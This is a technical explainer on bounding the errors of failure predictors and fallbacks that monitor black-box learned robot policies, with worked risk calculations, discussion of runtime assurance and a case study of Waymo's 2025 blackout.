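# Safety guarantees for black-box learned policies used outside their training conditions

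## The policy, the failure predictor and three sets of conditions

A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions and learns its behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules. Such policies fly drones and move robot arms, and sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee. One response is to leave the policy unchanged and add a second model that predicts during a run whether the policy will fail, so that a simpler system can take over first. Under certain conditions, an engineer can prove a limit on how often this second model will be wrong. The proof doesn't require access to the policy's internals or knowledge of how its makers trained it, but it does require an assumption about where the second model's data came from. Most problems with such guarantees come from that assumption.

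In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) tested a policy and a failure predictor on a small drone at Princeton University. The policy takes a depth image (a picture in which each pixel holds a distance) and selects one of a fixed set of short flight paths. In one version of the experiment, they scattered obstacles at random, then added more only in places that the first ones hid from the drone's view at its starting position. The policy picks its path from that position, and in simulation it crashed in about half of its runs. The failure predictor is a separate neural network that receives a new depth image twenty times a second, reads the latest four together, and outputs either "failure" or "no failure". When it outputs "failure", the drone abandons its path, stops and lands.

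Farid and colleagues treat the drone's policy as a black box, a fixed decision rule that one can run and observe but whose weights and internal activations are unavailable. A rollout is one complete run of the policy in one environment, labeled as a success or a failure. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as the obstacle field for the drone or the mugs on the table for the robot arm in the same paper. The second model, the failure predictor, raises an alarm when it predicts failure. The alarm triggers a fallback, which for the drone is stopping and landing and for a factory arm might be calling a human supervisor.

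Many people who use learned policies have to treat them as black boxes. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that failure detectors that read a policy's hidden states cannot work with closed-source models. Users can also lack information about the training data. Google DeepMind distributes its current small robot policy only to selected testers, and the model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes the training data in one sentence, as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. This gives a tester little basis for judging whether a particular warehouse resembles that data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) adds that operators often cannot tell whether the training data covered a situation densely enough for the policy to be reliable there, so a barely noticeable change in the surroundings may cause a failure.

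A rollout with a failure predictor can end in four ways. If the policy fails, the predictor either raised an alarm beforehand (a true positive) or did not (a false negative, or missed failure). If the policy succeeds, the predictor either raised no alarm (a true negative) or raised at least one (a false positive, or false alarm). "Fails" here means that the policy would fail without intervention. When an alarm stopped the drone, Farid and colleagues could not tell whether it would have crashed, so they re-ran those flights with the predictor switched off.

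In their notation y is 1 for a rollout that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, ŷ_t is 1 if the predictor outputs "failure" at time step t, and T_fail is the step at which the failure happens (for a successful rollout, one step past the end). The predictor is wrong about the rollout when

max ŷ_t (over all t < T_fail) ≠ y.

A single alarm anywhere before the failure makes the maximum equal to 1, so the formula scores each rollout once, as right or wrong. It counts an alarm one frame before the crash as right, which is generous because a drone needs time to stop.

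The missed-failure rate is the share of failing rollouts without an alarm in time, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rollouts fail, and that the predictor misses 10 of them and raises 80 false alarms. The missed-failure rate is then 10/200, or 5%, the false-alarm rate is 80/800, or 10%, and the overall error rate is 90/1,000, or 9%. The overall error rate can be misleading when failures are rare. If only 20 rollouts in 1,000 fail, a predictor that never raises an alarm misses every failure but is wrong on only 2% of rollouts.

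### Three sets of conditions

Three collections of environments are easily confused. The policy's developers train it in the first. Someone then runs the trained policy in the second, labels the rollouts, and uses them to build and certify the failure predictor. The third is the deployment conditions, where the robot does its work. Each collection is a distribution, meaning a rule (usually unknown) for how often each possible environment occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between two of these distributions, so the term is unclear unless both are named.

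The guarantee still holds when deployment conditions differ from the policy's training conditions, because the calculation doesn't use the policy's training history. To certify a predictor, one runs the policy in environments like those of deployment and counts the predictor's mistakes. If the policy performs badly there, the rollouts contain more crashes, and the predictor has more examples of what precedes a crash. Farid and colleagues chose the hidden obstacles for this reason, to create settings that were hard for the policy. The bound limits the predictor's errors, and a correctly predicted crash is not one of them. A mismatched policy still completes fewer runs. If the predictor correctly predicts failure in half of all runs, the drone will land early in half of them, undamaged but without finishing the flight.

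The policy does have to stay the same. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its on-device policy to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Adapting a policy this way produces a new policy that fails in its own ways, so rollouts of the old policy are no longer evidence about the new one.

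A predictor can miss many more failures when deployment conditions differ from those in its data. For example, a predictor might miss 2% of crashes into solid walls and 40% of crashes into glass doors. In the building where its makers collected their data, glass accounts for 5% of crashes, so the missed-failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or 3.9%. In a building where glass accounts for half of the crashes, the same predictor misses 21%. The 3.9% was correct, but only for the first building, even though the policy and predictor did not change. Farid and colleagues explicitly assume that deployment environments come from the same unknown distribution as the predictor's training environments, and they leave other cases to future work.

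Even their own flights did not clearly meet the assumption, because they trained and certified the drone's predictor in simulation and then flew a real drone. To keep the simulation close to the real flights, they recorded flight paths from the real drone and used them in the simulator. In the flight room, they located the drone and the obstacles with motion-capture cameras and generated artificial depth images from those positions. The theorem covers only the simulated environments. The error rates in the real flights stayed within the bounds, which is evidence, but not proof, that the simulator was good enough.

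The data behind the guarantee must match deployment, but it may be only part of the data behind the predictor. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) keep aside labelled cases, called calibration data, and use them solely to set an alarm threshold on a safety score. Only these cases have to match deployment. The score can be any function, built from any data. If it is poor, there are more false alarms, but the bound on missed failures still holds.

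### Why a whole rollout counts once

Statisticians usually assume that cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when they use old cases to draw conclusions about new ones. "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that the outcome of one case doesn't help predict the next. Rolls of a die are i.i.d., but images from a drone's camera aren't independent. At twenty frames a second, each image is nearly a copy of the one before, so a predictor that is wrong about an obstacle in one frame will probably be wrong about it in the next.

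Farid and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each rollout once. They draw an environment at random, run the policy in it, and use the formula above to reduce the whole run to a single result. The frames within a run are still correlated, but the drone's policy is deterministic, so for a given predictor the result depends only on the environment, and independent environments give independent results. This makes the sample much smaller. An hour of flight at twenty frames a second produces 72,000 images, but only 360 data points if each flight lasts ten seconds.

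Detectors that output a score instead of a yes or no can use the same technique. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitor two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. They smooth the score over time and keep only its highest value in each rollout. An alarm sounds as soon as the score passes a fixed threshold, so the highest value shows whether there was an alarm. A simple version of the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also takes the maximum over the rollout, and its guarantee assumes that calibration and test rollouts are i.i.d.

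Whole rollouts can also break the assumption. Fifty flights through one obstacle course are closer to a sample of one environment than a sample of fifty. Ward and colleagues list changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as things that tend to make deployment data differ from calibration data. If a gripper wears down over a month, the late rollouts differ from the early ones.

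Some guarantees need only a weaker property, exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them was equally likely. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, and some dependent cases are too. For example, cards drawn from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. If a new case is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, from highest to lowest.

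Luo and colleagues give a driving example of why the difference matters. Suppose that each calibration case is a short snippet from a different drive, and that the warning system is then used on several snippets from one new drive. Those snippets share a road, a driver and the weather, so they are not independent. Each one alone is still exchangeable with the calibration set, so a guarantee based on exchangeability applies to it.

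### One guarantee, clause by clause

Luo and colleagues can use about 30 recorded dangerous situations to set the threshold of a driver-warning system. If the next dangerous situation is exchangeable with those 30, the probability that the system fails to warn of it is at most 5%, averaged over the sets of 30 that the engineers might have collected.

The "if" refers to the requirement that calibration data match deployment. A "dangerous situation" corresponds to a rollout in which the drone fails, so the 5% is a share of failures. The 5% does not include false alarms, so a system that warned constantly would satisfy the guarantee.

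The chance of success when the alarm stays silent depends on how often the policy fails, so a missed-failure rate of 5% does not mean a 95% chance of success. With that rate and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a policy that fails in a fifth of its rollouts will fail in about 1.4% of the rollouts where the alarm stays silent. If it fails in half of its rollouts, the figure is about 5.3%. How well the policy suits its surroundings therefore still matters a good deal to anyone near the robot, even though the guarantee does not depend on it.

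This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but in practice everyone has only one set. An unlucky set of 30 can produce a threshold whose true missed-failure rate is well above 5%, with luckier sets offsetting it in the average. Farid and colleagues prove a high-confidence guarantee, a bound that holds for the particular predictor being used except with a small chosen probability of an unlucky data set. This kind of guarantee generally needs more data.

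The guarantee provides little information about the next single run, because the 5% is a miss rate over many draws of a dangerous situation. The rate may be far higher at dusk or in heavy rain if such cases are a small part of the mix. Misses may also cluster, because exchangeability with the calibration set does not make new cases independent of each other. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but should concern a company with a large fleet, where several warnings could fail together. They found little correlation between misses in two driving data sets, but the theorem does not guarantee the same elsewhere.

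Many recent detectors have a guarantee that limits false alarms. Ward and colleagues set their threshold from successful runs alone, so that at most a chosen share of future successful runs trigger an alarm. Huang and colleagues do the same, with a default target of 15%. Neither guarantee limits the share of failures that the detector misses, which matters more for a safety layer.

### Verification, retraining and anomaly detection

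Verifying a policy means proving that it satisfies a safety condition in every case that a mathematical model allows. Reachability analysis, for example, computes the states a robot could get into and checks whether any of them is a collision. Farid and colleagues object that such methods need an explicit description of the uncertainty, such as a limit on motor noise or a minimum gap between obstacles, and generally cannot handle policies that act on camera images. In *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues similarly caution that a formal guarantee holds only where its criteria, state estimates and assumptions about the dynamics represent the task accurately. Where they do, verification gives a stronger guarantee than a failure predictor can, because it covers every run rather than a percentage of them. A learned predictor doesn't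 need an explicit model, but it depends on how well it generalises beyond its data.

Someone who can only run a policy can't retrain it, because retraining changes the policy. Retraining also relies on failures that have already happened, as Agia notes, so the next failure still has to be detected. Other researchers bound a policy's performance before deployment. An operator then knows, for example, that one run in ten will fail, but gets no warning during the failing run.

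Anomaly detection is the closest method to failure prediction, and the two are easy to confuse. An anomaly detector computes a novelty score, which measures how much an observation differs from past data, and raises an alarm when the score is high. But Farid and colleagues observe that an environment can be extremely unusual and still harmless. For example, a corridor in an odd colour need not affect a drone that steers by distance. The opposite can happen with the hidden obstacles, where the view from the starting position may look ordinary even though the path ends in a crash. A predictor trained on labelled rollouts can tell these cases apart to the extent that its data contain both, so someone has to let the policy fail many times and record the failures.

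## Defining failure, warning time and the fallback

Labeling a rollout as a success or a failure requires a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Farid and colleagues count any collision between their drone and an obstacle as a failure. Their robot arm has to lift one of three mugs off a table, and it fails if it doesn't lift the mug or if the gripper hits the mug too hard before grasping it, for example by coming down on the rim. They define "too hard" as a force above 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram object, measured at the joint that carries the gripper. They use the same limit in simulation and on the real arm.

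The force limit is a choice, and the guarantee covers only failures as that limit defines them. A rollout that peaks at 19 newtons counts as a success even if it chips the mug. If an engineer later decides that 15 newtons is too much, she has to relabel the rollouts and recompute the bound. This takes little work if the logs contain the force readings, but she may have to repeat every rollout if they contain only the labels.

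The arm's definition also groups a mug that stays on the table with a mug that the gripper strikes, though the second failure can do much more damage. Suppose that 90 out of 100 failures are harmless failed lifts and 10 are hard contacts. A predictor that misses 5 of the 100 has a missed-failure rate of 5%, but all 5 could be hard contacts, which would be half of the damaging failures. When failures differ this much in severity, it is safer to label the damaging ones separately and bound the missed-failure rate among them alone, even though this leaves fewer examples.

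Failure is sometimes defined by a warning sign that is easier to measure than the harm itself, but an alarm that detects the sign accurately may still cause unnecessary stops. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that taxis down a runway and uses a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. The harm is leaving the runway, whose edge is 6 metres from the centre line. The alarm is meant to catch an earlier event, an estimate that is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. When failure was defined as that event, the system raised almost no false alarms, even with the limit on misses set at about 5%. But when they set the limit at 10% and checked what would have happened without the alarms, just over 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have failed. Nearly a fifth of the stops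 may therefore have been unnecessary, although few of them were false alarms by the first definition.

Warning signs can also be misleading at some stages of a task. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) score a robot arm's situation on whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A rule that the object must stay in view would count nearly every successful grasp as a failure, because the gripper blocks the view as it closes. Ahmed and Begum therefore train a small network on the outcomes of whole rollouts to decide how much each score matters at each stage. They still define failure by the outcome and use the scores only to help predict it.

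### How early an alarm must come

An alarm helps only if the fallback has time to finish. Farid and colleagues' drone takes about 0.5 seconds to slow to a stop, or 10 frames at 20 a second, so the lead time, the interval between the alarm and the collision, must be at least that long. Any delay between the image and the response adds to the required lead time. If computing a prediction took 0.1 seconds, the requirement would rise to 12 frames. A drone that brakes equally hard from twice the speed also takes twice as long to stop. The required lead time should therefore be based on the longest time the fallback could need, not the average time.

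Farid and colleagues' formula accepts any alarm before the failure step T_fail. To match the drone's real needs, one can require an alarm in a failing rollout at some step

t ≤ T_fail − 10.

The old rule still applies to successful rollouts, because any alarm during one is a false alarm, whenever it comes. Each rollout still counts once, so the same proof holds. The missed-failure rate can rise but not fall, since late alarms now count as misses. A collision within the first half second is a miss however good the predictor is, and only a check before take-off could prevent it.

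Asking for more warning also makes prediction harder. When obstacles are hidden, the drone may not see the one it will hit until it has flown part of its path. An earlier prediction relies on weaker evidence, so the predictor will miss more crashes or raise more false alarms. A faster fallback needs less warning, so it can lower the missed-failure rate without any change to the predictor.

### From prediction errors to harm

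Preventing an accident also requires the fallback to work after an alarm, so a bound on the predictor's errors is not enough to bound accidents. In 90 trials with the real arm, Farid and colleagues let the arm continue after an alarm to see whether the prediction was correct, which tested the predictor but involved no fallback. With the drone, an alarm triggered a landing. The predictor raised 14 alarms in 30 flights and missed no crash. Even if all 14 landings succeeded, that would be weak evidence that the landing fallback is reliable, since a fallback that fails 19% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row.

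Four numbers are enough for a simple calculation of the total risk. Let p be the share of runs in which the policy would fail by itself, m the missed-failure rate (with late alarms counted as misses), f the false-alarm rate, and q the share of alarms on which the fallback fails. Harm happens when the predictor misses a failure, or when it raises an alarm and the fallback then fails:

harm = p × m + q × [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f].

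The square brackets contain the share of all runs with an alarm, both correct and false. Suppose the policy fails in 10% of runs, the predictor misses 5% of failures and raises false alarms in 8% of successful runs, and the fallback fails 1% of the time. In 10,000 runs, the policy would fail in 1,000. The predictor misses 50 of these and raises an alarm in the other 950, as well as in 720 of the 9,000 runs that would have succeeded. The fallback therefore acts 1,670 times and fails about 17 times. Together with the 50 misses, this makes about 67 harmful runs, or 0.67%, compared with 10% without the predictor.

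The robot completes fewer runs with the alarm than without it. It completes only the runs in which the policy would succeed and no alarm is raised, which is 0.90 × 0.92, or 82.8% of all runs, compared with 90% for the policy alone. Another 16.5% of runs end safely but unfinished.

In the example, three quarters of the remaining harm comes from missed failures, but the fallback matters more when the policy is good. If the policy fails in only 0.1% of runs and the other three rates stay the same, about 99% of alarms are false and the fallback acts in about 8% of runs. The total harm is then 0.086%, hardly better than the 0.1% without any safety layer, and nearly all of it comes from the fallback. In general, the layer reduces harm only if the fallback's failure rate is lower than the fraction of alarms that are correct. In the first example that fraction is 57%, so almost any fallback helps,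 but in the second it is only about 1.2%, so a fallback that fails 2% of the time would make the robot more dangerous.

Using a single q also ignores the difference between correct and false alarms. The robot is close to trouble after a correct alarm, but usually not after a false one. If the fallback in the first example fails on 20% of correct alarms and 0.1% of false ones, the harm rises from 0.67% to 2.4%. Testing a drone's emergency landing in an empty room measures the failure rate after false alarms, but the rate after correct alarms matters far more here. A better test triggers the fallback when the predictor would raise an alarm.

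Harm never falls when any of the four numbers rises, so putting an upper limit for each into the formula gives an upper limit on harm. A bound on missed failures provides only the limit for m. If nobody knows how often the policy will fail in its new surroundings, setting p to 1 gives the worst case, which is 5.95% with the other rates from the first example. This is one way to cover a badly mismatched policy, provided the values of m and q still hold in those surroundings.

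### What each fallback assumes

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it is not safe everywhere. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails and comes down in trees or on a busy road. Engineers have developed several ways to ensure that a safe fallback exists before the robot needs it.

The Simplex architecture is older than today's learned policies. It was about twenty years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it to systems made of many components. It pairs an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with a simpler baseline controller. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one is about to break a safety limit. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, so they can use a neural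 network as the advanced controller without verifying it.

This general approach is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The paper's introduction also describes a disagreement about where to focus verification. Some engineers heavily verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that they can certify a system whose main controller they cannot verify. Others do not assume that the backup is safe.

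Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. They replace the advance proof for the baseline controller with checks while the system runs, and use no internal information about either controller. They prove that the architecture is safe and apply it to groups of robots and of F-16 aircraft, where the neural networks that fly the aircraft sometimes output unsafe commands. The architecture suits someone who has bought a policy without access to its weights. But only the controllers are black boxes, and checking a command before carrying it out still requires predicting where it will take the aircraft.

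A learned failure predictor can replace the Simplex monitor when no explicit safety limit is available, as with a policy that acts on camera images, but it will miss some failures. Even a perfect fallback can't prevent the failures the predictor misses, so in the first example above, harm would still occur in 0.5% of runs.

#### Planning so that a fallback always exists

Sinha and colleagues change how the robot behaves before any alarm. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. At each step, their version computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan can use only measurements that stay reliable when vision fails, such as speed. The fallback plan must also end in a recovery set, which is a set of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely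 without its vision. For the delivery drone, this could mean having landed somewhere other than the road.

In one simulation, the drone has to cross a road. It slows down on the near side, where it can still land, and crosses only once it has found a fallback plan that reaches the far side. A drone with a comparison controller starts looking for a landing plan only after its vision fails, and it crashes onto the road. The drone with the better fallback flies somewhat slower even in runs without an alarm, and the calculation above doesn't include this slowdown.

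Sinha and colleagues prove that the fallback keeps the robot within its limits if the alarm comes in time, so q is zero under their assumptions. This lets them convert a bound on missed vision faults into a bound on the whole system's failures, adding a term for any shift between the calibration runs and deployment. They calibrated the aircraft's alarm on 100 simulated runs and tested it on 900 others. With the permitted risk set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

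The method assumes that the engineer has a model of how the robot moves, a limit on disturbances such as wind, measurements that remain accurate when vision fails, and a known recovery set. It also assumes that the planner can find a safe plan at the start. In these experiments, the neural network only estimates the robot's position, while the planner chooses the actions. Sinha and colleagues mention that the method could instead adjust another controller's output as little as possible, which is closer to what the owner of a black-box policy needs. Their system never returns to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the run.

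#### Learned safety filters

Engineers who can't write down a model of the robot and its surroundings can try to learn one. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a world model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of each possible action. From its predictions they learn a value that measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best from then on. When the policy proposes an action that would bring the robot too close to failure by this measure, a safety filter replaces it with a backup action. The proposed actions can come from any policy, including a person with a joystick.

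The world model can be wrong about situations missing from its data. In a toy example, the training data include no car entering a certain obstacle, and when a simulated car drives into it, the model predicts that the car will jump to safety. To catch such errors, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement among them as a hazard in itself. If even the backup action leads to strong disagreement, the filter has no reliable action left, so the robot halts and asks for human help. In a robot version of the block-stacking game Jenga, the filter kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, but halted the robot when the camera image differed greatly from the training data.

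In a simulated task of pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, the policy alone failed in 41% of 1,000 starts. A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced this to 30%. Seo and colleagues' main version reduced it to 20%, with another 8% of runs neither finished nor failed. A variant that also reacted to ordinary randomness failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished. These are useful improvements, but a 20% failure rate is still far above the 1% in the worked example. Seo and colleagues use a statistical guarantee to set the disagreement threshold. The guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, and they say it does not cover the safety of the whole system.

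Ahmed and Begum's fallback corrects the policy's action and lets the task continue. They train a network to score how safe each action is, and when the score gets too low, they adjust the action in the direction that raises the score fastest. If this works, a false alarm need not stop the task from being completed. The assurance is empirical and applies only near the conditions in their simulator, with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres or turned by up to 30 degrees. Their method uses the policy's own image-processing layers, so a strictly black-box policy would need a separate image network.

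A common difficulty with learned fallbacks is that fog or an unfamiliar object can cause both the policy and the fallback to fail, particularly if they use the same camera. The value of q measured in ordinary conditions may then be much too low for the conditions in which most alarms occur.

### When many alarms come at once

A robot can rely on a person for help only if someone is free, the connection works and the robot is safe while it waits. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that handing over to a human is always safe. A person usually needs much longer than half a second to understand a situation, so in practice the robot first has to reach a state where it can wait safely.

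Whether an operator is free depends on the other robots. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots starts 600 runs an hour and the predictor raises alarms in 16.7% of them, as in the first example, which is about 100 alarms an hour. Four operators who each need two minutes per alarm can handle 120, so waits are usually short. If bad weather doubles the number of alarms to 200, the queue grows by 80 every hour, and a robot that raises an alarm after one hour waits 40 minutes. This can happen without any change in the missed-failure rate. A value of q measured on one robot with an attentive operator is therefore a poor guide to this situation.

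A similar problem affected Waymo's robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

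According to a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some traffic lights were out from noon, but there were no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and responses slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The stop count overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary reasons. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

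These requests are not alarms from a predictor with a proven error bound, but they add to human helpers' workload in the same way. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The main evidence comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how the event looks. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing three weeks later, the company's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to say how many cars had stalled. The filing with the figures followed at the end of January.

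The power cut also shows why robots' requests for help are hard to treat separately. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so an operator may have to free one car before the next can move. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo attributes its delays to the number of requests, but a fallback that depends on a phone network could fail in the same event that triggers the alarms.

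Waymo has since added an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An operator of failure predictors could do the same, but raising fewer alarms in a blackout changes the alarm rule. If the old rule came with a bound on missed failures, the operator would have to establish a new one using runs from blackouts.

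## Collecting rollouts and training the predictor from outside the policy

The owner of a closed policy can collect rollouts as Farid and colleagues do, by running it in randomly drawn environments and recording which runs fail. Those environments have to represent the places where the robot will work. If a drone will serve forty warehouses, a hundred flights in the nearest one are weak evidence about the other thirty-nine, so it is better to pick warehouses, times of day and shelf layouts at random, in roughly the proportions of actual use. An engineer who wants more examples of crashes can add extra flights in difficult places to the training data if she uses Luo and colleagues' method, but not to the calibration data. She can't do this with Farid and colleagues' method, because the training environments also have to match deployment.

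During collection, the policy stays frozen and the alarm stays disconnected, because if the alarm ended a run early, the log wouldn't show whether that run would have failed. The log should contain every signal the predictor will have in normal use, plus the outcome and the time of any failure. The predictor shouldn't be trained on anything else. For example, a motion-capture system can locate every obstacle in a laboratory, but a predictor trained on those positions wouldn't work in a warehouse without motion capture.

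The engineer then divides the data into training, calibration and test sets, with each environment in only one set. Suppose she has 1,000 obstacle courses with one ten-second flight through each, or 200,000 frames at 20 frames a second. If she assigns frames to the sets at random, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set, taken a twentieth of a second earlier or later. A network can do well on that test by memorising how the flight through each course ended, which doesn't help on a new course. She can prevent this by assigning whole courses to the sets, with 600 for training, 200 for calibration and 200 for testing. Some policies act partly at random, so flights through the same course may end differently, but they still belong in the same set.

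A predictor runs at every moment of a rollout, so each moment needs its own label, not just the rollout's final outcome. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, label each short sequence of images and actions by whether the robot is safe k steps later. For Farid and colleagues' drone, which needs 10 frames to stop, k would have to be at least 10. A label for one future moment can miss a brief failure, such as a car that leaves the track and returns before step k. To avoid this, a sequence can be labelled unsafe if any failure occurs within the next k steps.

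### What simulation adds and what it risks

Crashes in simulation damage no hardware, and the simulator records exactly when they happen. Simulation can also provide many more runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested its detectors on up to 2,000 simulated runs per task and condition, but on no more than 50 with a real robot, because real runs take a lot of human time.

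Simulated failures may differ from real ones. If the simulator has too much friction, a gripper may hold objects it would drop in reality, and the predictor's training data will not include what precedes a drop. A predictor trained on photographs can also make more errors on simulated images. Agia used a general-purpose vision-language model, which answers questions about images and video, to judge whether a robot was making progress. The model did better on video of a real robot than on simulated video, perhaps because the real images were closer to its training data.

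An alarm threshold that works in simulation may also fail on hardware. Xu and colleagues set thresholds from successful runs in ordinary conditions. In simulation, these still worked when the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimetres mid-run. On the real robot, most detectors got worse when the starting conditions changed, and some raised an alarm in every successful run. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the changes on the real robot were different, such as a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it. Still, the hardware results are a good reason to train on simulated rollouts and save the real ones for calibration and testing.

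### What the predictor can read

A predictor that reads only cameras and other sensors works with any policy. Examples are Farid and colleagues' drone predictor and Agia's vision-language model, which receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit.

The owner of a robot can usually also record the policy's actions, since the motors have to receive them. Xu and colleagues designed FAIL-Detect to use observations, actions or both. The published version is not fully outside the policy, however, because they trained its image encoder (a network that condenses an image into a list of numbers) jointly with the policy. The owner of a closed policy would have to substitute another encoder. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for one version of FAIL-Detect, using DINO, a general-purpose image network.

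Some methods need many action samples from the same situation. Many recent policies are generative, meaning they draw each action at random from a learned distribution, so the spread of these samples shows the policy's uncertainty. Sampling doesn't require the weights, but it does require being able to query the policy repeatedly without moving the robot. Software that returns a single command at each step doesn't allow this.

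Other methods use the policy's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that its network computes. SAFE, which Bhardwaj and colleagues use as a comparison, trains a classifier on these activations to predict whether a run will succeed. Their own method uses the activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, computes a novelty score from the output of the policy's image encoder.

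Without access to the policy's internals, SAFE, the progress estimate and FIPER's novelty score cannot be used as published, and FAIL-Detect's observation-based scores need a new encoder. Methods that sample the policy repeatedly can be used only if the supplier permits the extra queries.

Without access to the policy's internals, a detector may do slightly worse or much worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared detectors on 600 simulated runs of the policy π0.5, half of them failures. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SAFE reached 0.93, and the version of FAIL-Detect with DINO features reached 0.88. On a real robot arm, they scored single moments instead of whole runs, and the DINO version averaged about 0.5 across six tasks. A version of FAIL-Detect that reads the policy's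 activations averaged 0.76. These two versions also calculate their scores differently, so the difference in features may not explain the whole gap.

### Learning from failures or only from successes

A supervised failure classifier needs labelled examples of successes and failures, while the novelty scores in FAIL-Detect and FIPER need only successes. The main argument for novelty scores is that failures are dangerous to collect and too varied to list. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot policy for placing a square on a peg dropped the square early, dropped it late, placed it at several wrong angles or never picked it up. A classifier trained on drops might miss the wrong angles. But a data set without failures can't support a bound on missed failures. Agia makes this point about his own detector, and the guarantees for FAIL-Detect and FIPER likewise limit only false alarms.

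Bhardwaj and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct comparison of SAFE with one version of FAIL-Detect, since both read the same activations. SAFE was also trained on 300 failing runs. In simulation, SAFE scored 0.93 and FAIL-Detect scored 0.90, a small gain for so many failing runs. On the real arm, the published overall figures are 0.73 for SAFE and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, but averaging the published per-task figures gives 0.58 and 0.76, which reverses the order. Ten failing runs per task are too few to show which approach is better.

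#### Random network distillation

Several of these detectors measure novelty with random network distillation, a technique that researchers first developed to encourage learning programs to explore. It uses two neural networks:

1. The target network g gets random weights, which never change. Its outputs are arbitrary, but it always gives the same output for the same input.
2. The second network, f, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on observations from successful runs.
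3. After training, f also stays fixed. For each new observation o, the novelty score is the distance between the two outputs, ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

The target follows no general rule that f could learn, so f can match it only on inputs similar to its training inputs. For a familiar image, the target might output 0.70 and f 0.69, giving a score of 0.01. For an unfamiliar image, the target might output −0.40 and f 0.50, giving a score of 0.90. Real networks output long lists of numbers instead of one.

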